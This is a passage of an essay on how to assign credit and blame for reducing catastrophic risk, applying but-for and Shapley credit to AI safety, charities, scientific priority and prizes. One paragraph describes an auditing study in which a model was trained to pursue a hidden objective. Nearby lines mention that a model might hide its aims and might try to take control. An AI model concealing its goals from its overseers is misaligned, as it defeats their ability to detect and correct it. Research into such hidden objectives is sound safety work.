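Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without RLHF if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo responded by citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. This finding counts against Christiano's argument only if the larger model had already been trained on good examples, as Ngo believes it was. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, noted that RLHF had probably fitted the smaller model to the tastes of the people who judged it. Ngo accepted that this could make RLHF's advantage much smaller.

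Estimates of the total speed-up vary widely. One reader who replied to Ngo thinks safety advocates brought AI forward by two to four years at most, because computing power was growing anyway and other organisations were already building larger models by 2012. The similar history implies a speed-up of 6 to 12 months. Google showed a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, which favours a smaller speed-up, but Google did not release a public chatbot until after ChatGPT.

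Ngo thinks nobody can reliably work out effects as large as those of speeding up AI, so he does not claim to know that it was bad for the world. He is confident, though, that people who produce the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. He is less interested in causal contribution than in evidence about whom to trust next, and that evidence depends partly on what people could have foreseen. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of most alignment research, had praised a later RLHF paper for measuring the point at which the method broke down. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

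Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, gave the most detailed defence. He agreed that much alignment work had made AI more valuable and so attracted investment, but he thought Ngo had assumed that its benefits were close to zero. Marks argued that today's models could have turned out worse. They might have done far more damage, reasoned in a form that people can't read, or been useless for loosely defined tasks such as investigating an incident, which would have made them little help in safety research. Ngo replied that most of this was luck. Marks accepted that luck needed to be separated from useful work, which neither of them had done.

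### Credit below zero

But-for credit and the Shapley value can both be negative, because a group can leave the risk higher than it would otherwise have been. Publication dates and citation counts can't show that a group increased the risk, and neither can Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, which run from zero to one.

Suppose a warner and a team of engineers together remove 60 units of risk by developing ways to control AI, but their work also adds 40 units by attracting money that brings dangerous systems sooner. Neither party has any effect alone. Additivity lets us divide the two effects separately, so each party gets 30 units for the first and −20 for the second, a net credit of 10. If their work adds 70 units instead of 40, each gets 30 − 35 = −5.

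An evaluator who is unsure which figure is right can average them, weighting each by its probability. If *q* is the probability that the contributors added 70 units, each contributor's expected credit is 10(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 10 − 15*q*, which is negative when *q* exceeds two thirds.

The good and bad effects may also have different causes. In the next table, the warner and the engineers remove 60 units, while the warner and a group of company founders inspired by the warning add 70.

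| | Warner | Engineers | Founders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Risk added | −35 | 0 | −35 | −70 |
| Net credit | −5 | 30 | −35 | −10 |

Here the field as a whole has increased the risk, while the engineers have reduced it. Percentages are useless in such a case, because the engineers' share of the total would be −300%. A net figure can also hide how much somebody did. Two people who together removed 1,000 units of risk and added 980 would get 10 each, the same as two who removed 60 and added 40, so an evaluator should report both the risk removed and the risk added.

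The two effects may not be fully separate either, because chatbots gave safety researchers realistic systems to study. If 20 of the 60 units removed also required the founders' products, the founders get a third of the credit for those 20. Their net credit rises from −35 to −28.3, the engineers' falls from 30 to 26.7, and the warner's falls from −5 to −8.3.

An evaluator must also measure the good and bad effects against the same baseline. One reply to Ngo calls it "a kind of accounting fraud" when people claim the benefits of their work but excuse the harm because somebody else would have caused it. If a rival would have built the chatbot a year later, the rival might well have developed RLHF too. An evaluator who reduces the engineers' blame because of that rival must also reduce their credit.

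Holding back is harder to credit than acting. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models space to write out their thoughts and software to help them carry out tasks. The group expected these ideas to speed up AI, so it published nothing and worked on theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit says "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." Others soon had similar ideas, so the group's restraint probably caused only a short delay and earns little but-for credit, though it may still deserve praise.

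Another reader suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of a dangerous idea, so that its author could later prove they had it first without revealing it in the meantime. Someone else objected that vague ideas are easy to have, and that proving you had a good version would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A third suggestion was to give no credit for restraint and instead charge people for the harm they cause, as a government taxes pollution. This requires estimating the harm, but not listing everything people decided against doing.

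### Evidence that could fix the sign

In the example with two contributors, each one's credit is half the difference between the risk they removed and the risk they added. Credit is therefore positive if they removed more risk than they added, and negative if they added more.

Company records could show how much the advocates sped up AI. The most useful would be Google's and Meta's plans from before ChatGPT, because those companies relied less on people from the safety movement. If Google was a few months from releasing its own chatbot, the advocates added little risk by helping OpenAI release one first. Amodei says that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back, but its records would be less useful because the company probably would not have existed without the advocates. Records are also more reliable than people's memories. Ngo first wrote that Amodei had been unwilling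 to delay a paper on how models improve with scale, then withdrew the claim when readers produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

Even a large speed-up might not have added risk. Some researchers defended faster progress by citing an *overhang*, a stock of computing power that a later discovery could suddenly put to use. If AI advances early, while chips are scarce, each step towards dangerous systems takes longer and people have more time to respond. Ngo objects that ChatGPT also drew enormous investment into chip production. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. A defender replied that the same investment would have come whenever the race began, and would have grown faster if the race had begun later. Records of what limited chip production before 2022 would help settle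 this. If factories had spare capacity, ChatGPT probably increased the supply of chips. If they were already at full capacity, the overhang argument is stronger.

It is hardest to establish how much risk safety methods remove, because a method can work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. Researchers can test methods by hiding a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. One of the successful teams was not allowed to use the main interpretability tool and searched the training data instead. In this test, access to the model and its data made more difference than interpretability, whose but-for credit was close to zero.

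Repeating such tests on each new generation of models would show whether the methods still work. Marks hopes that each generation will be safe enough to help make the next one safe. Ngo doubts that anyone could tell how close a generation had come to taking control until one succeeded. Planted faults provide an earlier signal, although a capable model might hide its own aims better than researchers can hide a fault. If teams find fewer planted faults as models improve, evaluators should lower their estimate of the 60 units removed. Once that estimate falls below 40, the warner and the engineers have done more harm than good.

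## Choosing a rule by what it rewards

People who want credit will choose projects that earn it under whatever rule is in use. We can therefore judge a rule by asking whether people who each try to earn as much credit as possible end up doing as much good as possible. Sempere claims that they do if each person's credit is their Shapley value. This is true in his examples but not in general.

### Two donors and two researchers

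His example of two donors, Alice and Bob, supports the claim. Under but-for credit, they may keep funding a joint project worth 15 units, while Shapley credit leads them to fund separate projects worth 20 units in total.

The total first drops to 10, however, because the first donor to leave the joint project makes the other's donation useless. If Bob has already spent his money, Alice's departure lowers the total by 5 units, and he can't follow her to make up the loss. But-for credit would correctly lead her to stay. Shapley credit gives better results here only because both donors are free to move.

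Suppose two researchers can each work on problem X or problem Y. Solving X is worth 10 units however many people work on it, and solving Y is worth 4. Either researcher can solve either problem alone.

| Where they work | Total | But-for credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on X | 10 | 0 each | 5 each |
| One on X, one on Y | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Both on Y | 4 | 0 each | 2 each |

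Under Shapley credit, both people choose X, because each earns 5 there and would earn only 4 on Y, and the total is 10. Under but-for credit, a second person on X earns nothing, so one of them moves to Y and the total is 14. Parfit's first rescue mission has the same structure, since an equal share of the credit for saving the miners draws an unneeded fifth rescuer to the platform.

Sempere's informal proof treats each dollar as a contributor and assumes the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar get funded first. But a dollar's Shapley value is its share of what all the dollars achieved together, which can be much more than the next dollar would add. In the example, the second researcher on X gets credit for 5 units even though they add nothing.

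### What each rule guarantees

Engineers face a similar problem when they program a group of vehicles or sensors to choose their own tasks. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, compare but-for and Shapley credit as goals for these machines. They look for stable arrangements, in which no machine can gain credit by changing only its own task.

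Under but-for credit, the best arrangement is always stable. A person's choice of task doesn't affect what the others would achieve without her, so switching tasks changes her credit and the total by the same amount. No switch can raise the total at the best arrangement, so no one can gain credit by switching.

Worse arrangements can be stable too. In an example from Marden and Roughgarden, Ann can work on problem 1 or 2, and Ben on problem 2 or 3. One person achieves 1 unit on problem 1 or 2 but only 0.41 on problem 3, and two people on problem 2 achieve 1.41. The best total is 2, with Ann on problem 1 and Ben on problem 2. But suppose Ann is on problem 2 and Ben on problem 3, for a total of 1.41. If each is credited with what they add, neither has a reason to move, because Ann would add 1 on either of her problems and Ben 0.41 on either of his. Under Shapley credit, Ben would join Ann for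 half of 1.41, about 0.71. Her share would also fall to 0.71, so she would move to problem 1, raising the total to 2.

In Marden and Roughgarden's setting, Shapley credit always allows at least one stable arrangement, but the best arrangement may not be stable, as with problems X and Y. If each extra person on a task adds less than the one before, any stable arrangement under either rule achieves at least half of the best possible total. They left open which rule has the better guarantee in general.

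This protection disappears when people need each other. Sempere imagines twenty people who are all indispensable to a project worth 100 units. Each could do 10 units of good alone. Under but-for credit, they could all stay with the project and achieve 100 units when they could achieve 200 separately. They could stay even if the project were worth only 11 units, because each would lose credit for 11 by leaving and gain only 10. Shapley credit would give each of them about half a unit for staying, so they would leave.

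Shapley credit can also break up a group that ought to stay together. Suppose the warner F, the field builder B and the engineers E avert 90 units of harm together, but each could instead avert 20 units of some other harm.

| What happens under Shapley credit | Total averted |
|---|---|
| All three work on the danger | 90 |
| B leaves, because her share is 18.3 | 60 |
| F leaves, because her share without B is 15 | 50 |
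| E leaves, because the engineers avert only 10 alone | 60 |

But-for credit would have kept all three together, since the smallest of their credits is 50, and so would an equal split of 30 each. Once they had separated, however, neither but-for nor Shapley credit would bring them back, because the first to return would avert at most 10 units and give up 20. Someone would have to persuade all three to return at once. That is a field builder's job, but a rule based on one person's move at a time gives no one a reason to do it.

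### How priority spreads researchers

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends giving all the credit to whoever is first, even though a close second may have worked just as hard, because the rule spreads researchers over different lines of work. He thinks it suits science especially well because a second success usually adds little. Rubin and Schneider explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that scientists in his model weigh a programme's chance of success against their own chance of getting the credit, so the most promising programme attracts the most people but not everyone.

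Two equally fast researchers on problem X would each finish first half the time, so each would expect 5 units of credit, the same as a Shapley share, and both would stay. A third would expect only 3.3 units on X and would choose Y. The priority rule therefore spreads researchers across problems, but it can put too many on the leading problem first. It does better when everybody knows which researcher is faster, because the slower one would then expect nothing from X and go straight to Y.

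Giving full credit to everyone who succeeds is much worse. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) show in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* that everybody may then choose the same problem. Suppose fifty researchers can each solve any one of fifty problems, of which forty-nine are worth 1 unit and one is worth 1.01. All fifty will solve the one worth 1.01, so the total is 1.01 units instead of 50.01.

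Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, study a model in which everyone who solves a problem shares the credit equally. According to the summary in *The Authorship Dilemma* (Ackerman and Brânzei, 2012), they conclude that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved. Suppose that solving problem Y is worth 40 units but each researcher has only a 10% chance of doing so, which makes an attempt worth 4 units on average. Solving X is still worth 10, and anyone can do it. A researcher who shares the credit for X with one other gets 5, so she will move to Y only if the credit for solving it exceeds 50, which is more than it is worth. Scientists who complain that their field overvalues its hardest problems may therefore be right, but the field may still need the extra credit to draw researchers to those problems.

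Unfair credit between people can have the same effect. If a famous colleague would get nearly all the credit for solving X, an unknown researcher does better working on Y. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, note that in Kleinberg and Oren's model the Matthew effect can therefore help distribute scientists efficiently, although in some cases no adjustment of the credit system is enough. Raising the reward for Y seems better because it doesn't require treating anyone unfairly.

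Carmon and colleagues suggest a penalty for being beaten to a result. If each researcher on X lost 2 units whenever the other also solved it, each would expect 3 units from X, and one would leave for Y. With equally able researchers, a well-chosen penalty raises the guaranteed minimum from about half of the best total to more than two thirds. They think researchers already feel something like this penalty, through wasted effort and disappointment.

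In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined 1,611 races in which teams had independently finished the same protein structure before either result was public. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, which left them with 44% of the pair's total, whereas strict priority would have given them nothing. But structural biologists surveyed expected to lose 59%, which would leave them with about 29% of the total. They also put the chance of losing such a race at 27%, when it was about 3%. Researchers choose projects based on what they expect, so this field probably behaves more like a winner-take-all contest than its citations suggest.

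Rubin and Schneider make a more serious objection to Strevens. His model assumes that the community rewards whoever was first. In practice, each scientist credits the person she first hears about, which gives well-connected people an advantage. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Hardly anyone noticed, and John Bell, who found the flaw independently, received the credit in the 1960s. Rubin and Schneider argue that this pattern disadvantages marginalized groups and can push researchers away from the best distribution across projects. Someone who expects to be ignored has little reason to look for unnoticed dangers, however good she would be at finding them.

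Credit for a first step can also draw people away from the rest of the work. Bergstrom and colleagues show that letting scientists publish partial results can slow the solution of a problem, because some collect the credit for the easy stages and leave. A warning is a kind of partial result. Rewarding it separately makes sense if the warner has nothing to offer the engineers, but it makes less sense if she is one of the few people who could help build the remedy.

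### Charities with the same goal

Most charities and public funders want the same broad outcomes, so they could agree on a plan instead of competing for credit. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim argues that but-for reasoning discourages this. A charity that counts only the difference it makes will prefer others to fund shared goals so that it can spend its own money elsewhere. He cites GiveWell, which considered whether large public funders would spend less on malaria if GiveWell spent more. He thinks GiveWell modelled these funders as opponents when it could have cooperated with them.

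In his main example, three teams could each try to make a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If the other two are sure to try, a team makes a difference only when it succeeds and both others fail, which has a 12.5% chance of happening. The three teams' figures add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Funders who looked at each team separately might therefore support none of them.

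A reply in the discussion under the essay puts numbers on this. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2.

| Teams that try | Expected value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If two teams are certain to try, the third adds 1 unit at a cost of 2 and should stay out. In Manheim's scenario, all three teams make the mistake of using the 12.5% figure, which is correct only if the other two go ahead, so all three drop out. A team that expected the others to drop out would see that it could add 4 units at a cost of 2.

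Shapley credit leads to the opposite error. With three teams in the field, each gets a third of 7 units, or 2.33, which is more than its cost. All three go ahead, and the net benefit is 1 instead of 2. Another reader pointed out that a team would also compare this small surplus with its other options, which may keep one team out, but only if those options happen to be good enough.

The critics propose that the teams talk to each other, work out which combination does the most good, and carry it out. If they share a goal, nobody needs to calculate credit. Manheim answered that funders often can't coordinate so easily, and that they respond to each other's decisions year after year. He adopted the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that Shapley values apply while other people's decisions are still "live". After a longer exchange, he accepted that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing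 what to fund, but he maintained that the advice to "just model counterfactuals better" doesn't explain how to cooperate.

The critics are right about the rule, and Manheim is right that many funders apply it badly. A good but-for estimate includes how other funders will respond, this year and later. If GiveWell's malaria grants lead a public funder to withdraw, GiveWell should count the loss, but also whatever good the public funder does with the money it saves. GiveWell could also ask the public funder what it plans to do.

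Work that looks duplicated can be valuable for reasons that a simple model leaves out. One reader noted that many Americans would have refused a Chinese vaccine, and that two bed-net charities may each have donors who would not give to the other. A but-for estimate can include these effects only if somebody knows about them.

### Prizes for averted disasters

The 2021 Future of Life Award, given for protecting the ozone layer, went to Joseph Farman and Susan Solomon for their work on the ozone hole, and to Stephen Andersen for working with companies to replace CFCs. Andersen's inclusion matters most here, because persuading many companies to change their processes produces no single discovery that a science prize could recognise.

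Such a prize is a weak financial incentive. Farman's paper appeared 36 years before the award, and he died in 2013. Even if he had known in 1985 that $50,000 would come 36 years later, it would have been worth only about $8,600 to him then, at an interest rate of 5%. The award is more likely to have an effect by showing younger people that somebody notices this kind of work. For that purpose, the choice of winners matters more than the exact shares.

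Research on the order of authors' names offers some evidence on whether the winners should get equal amounts, since alphabetical order gives co-authors equal credit. In Ackerman and Brânzei's model, equal credit encourages the strongest researchers to work together on hard problems, while ordering by contribution leads to more papers and more partnerships. Suppose two equally able people can do four times as much together as either can alone. Neither will accept less than a quarter of the credit, since each could get that much alone. Ackerman and Brânzei also show that any fixed split lets somebody take credit for a partner's effort, because people's contributions vary.

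Handfield and Zollman (2025), in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, favour listing authors in order of contribution. They find that people collaborate less when the order ignores who did what, since those who did exceptional work resent getting no recognition for it. They also distinguish two functions of credit, motivating people and informing outsiders about who contributed. Equal prizes can still motivate, but they give a funder little information about whom to back next. A committee can make up for this by publishing its reasons for each choice.

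### Paying after the result is known

Retroactive funders pay for work after seeing what it achieved. With *impact certificates*, people sell the credit for a project, so an investor can pay for the work at the start and sell the certificate to a retroactive funder later. In 2015 Paul Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tried this on a small scale by buying certificates for work people had already finished.

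Optimism, which runs a network for processing cryptocurrency transactions, has held much larger rounds, though without certificates. It divided $1 million among 58 projects in 2021, 10 million of its own tokens among 195 projects in 2023, and 30 million tokens among 501 projects in a round that ended in January 2024. Few voters can look closely at hundreds of projects. In another round later in 2024, they instead chose how much weight to give measures such as the number of users, and a formula divided the money. Such measures show how active a project is but not what its users would have done without it, and a project that averts a disaster may have no users to count.

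If F, B and E all sold certificates for their but-for credit, the buyer would pay for 210 units and get 90. The shares therefore have to add up to the total, as Shapley shares do. But if each had costs worth 20 units, B would lose money on her Shapley share of 18.3 and would not take part next time. A buyer who knows the costs can cover them first, for 60 units in all, and then divide the remaining 30. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies the harder case, where costs are private and the budget is limited, and proves that sharing by Shapley value may then have no stable outcome, meaning that somebody would always want to join or leave.

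Paying only for success also encourages gambling with other people's safety. Suppose a project is equally likely to avert 100 units of harm or to cause 200. On average, it causes a net 50 units of harm. But if a funder pays for the harm averted and nobody is charged for the harm caused, the project's certificate is worth 50 units to an investor at the start. A retroactive funder can reduce this problem by refusing to pay for projects that were bad bets when they began, even if they turned out well.

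### Ways to game the rules

Exaggerating the danger benefits nearly everyone who worked to reduce it. If F persuades a judge that the harm would have been 900 units instead of 90, everyone's credit rises under both the but-for rule and the Shapley value, so no other contributor has a reason to correct her. Someone with no share in the credit should therefore set the baseline. A fixed prize fund also helps, because exaggerating the harm doesn't increase the amount to divide.

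Keeping warners honest about their confidence is harder, because a successful warning prevents the event that would have tested it. A judge can instead score the claims that can still be checked, such as whether a chemical reaches the stratosphere. One common method is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Someone who claims certainty when the evidence supports a 2% chance can expect a score of 0.98, while someone who says 2% can expect about 0.02.

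Under every rule, contributors can gain credit by splitting themselves or their work into more parts. The earlier examples showed how this increases an organisation's Shapley share. Under the but-for rule, if the engineers divide into two teams and neither can build anything without the other, each can claim the full 90 units. Under priority, a researcher can divide one finding among several papers and be first with each. A judge can remove most of this advantage by settling the list of contributors before anyone knows the reward. The judge should also recalculate the shares with related teams merged to see how much the result depends on the list.

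The rules also give people a reason to discourage substitutes. F loses credit if a second warner could replace her, and B loses credit if she trains someone who could run the field equally well. Yet both changes make the world safer. A funder who wants field builders to prepare successors will have to reward that directly, for instance by making a later grant depend on whether the organisation still works well after its founder leaves.

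People can also claim other contributors' work. A funder can check for this by asking everyone to estimate their own share at the same time and seeing how far the total exceeds 100%. A better method is to ask each person only about the others. Ackerman and Brânzei mention a result by de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, who looked for rules under which nobody's report affects their own share and the division matches the reports whenever they agree. For three people, such as F, B and a representative of the engineers, exactly one rule meets both conditions. Nobody gains directly from lying under this rule, though two friends could still overstate each other's work.

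Finally, an organisation can choose whichever rule makes it look best. In Sempere's example of four parties who are all needed to save a life, suppose each spends $5,000. Each would report a cost of $5,000 per life under the but-for rule and $20,000 under the Shapley value. If only one of them switches to Shapley values, it will look four times as expensive as the others although its work has not changed. A funder who compares organisations should therefore require them all to use the same rule.

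### A rule for each use

| Use | Rule | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to fund or work on next | But-for credit, including other people's responses | Ask the other funders about their plans, and compare joint plans by their total benefit |
| Dividing a fixed prize or retroactive payment | Shapley shares, after covering everyone's costs | Settle the list of contributors first, then recalculate with related teams merged |
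| Honouring a discovery or first warning | Priority | Search for earlier and less famous sources |
| Judging a warner's foresight | Expected responsibility, given the evidence at the time | Include the person's failed warnings |
| Writing a history | But-for credit for each contributor, without adding the credits up | State the baseline and how soon a substitute might have appeared |
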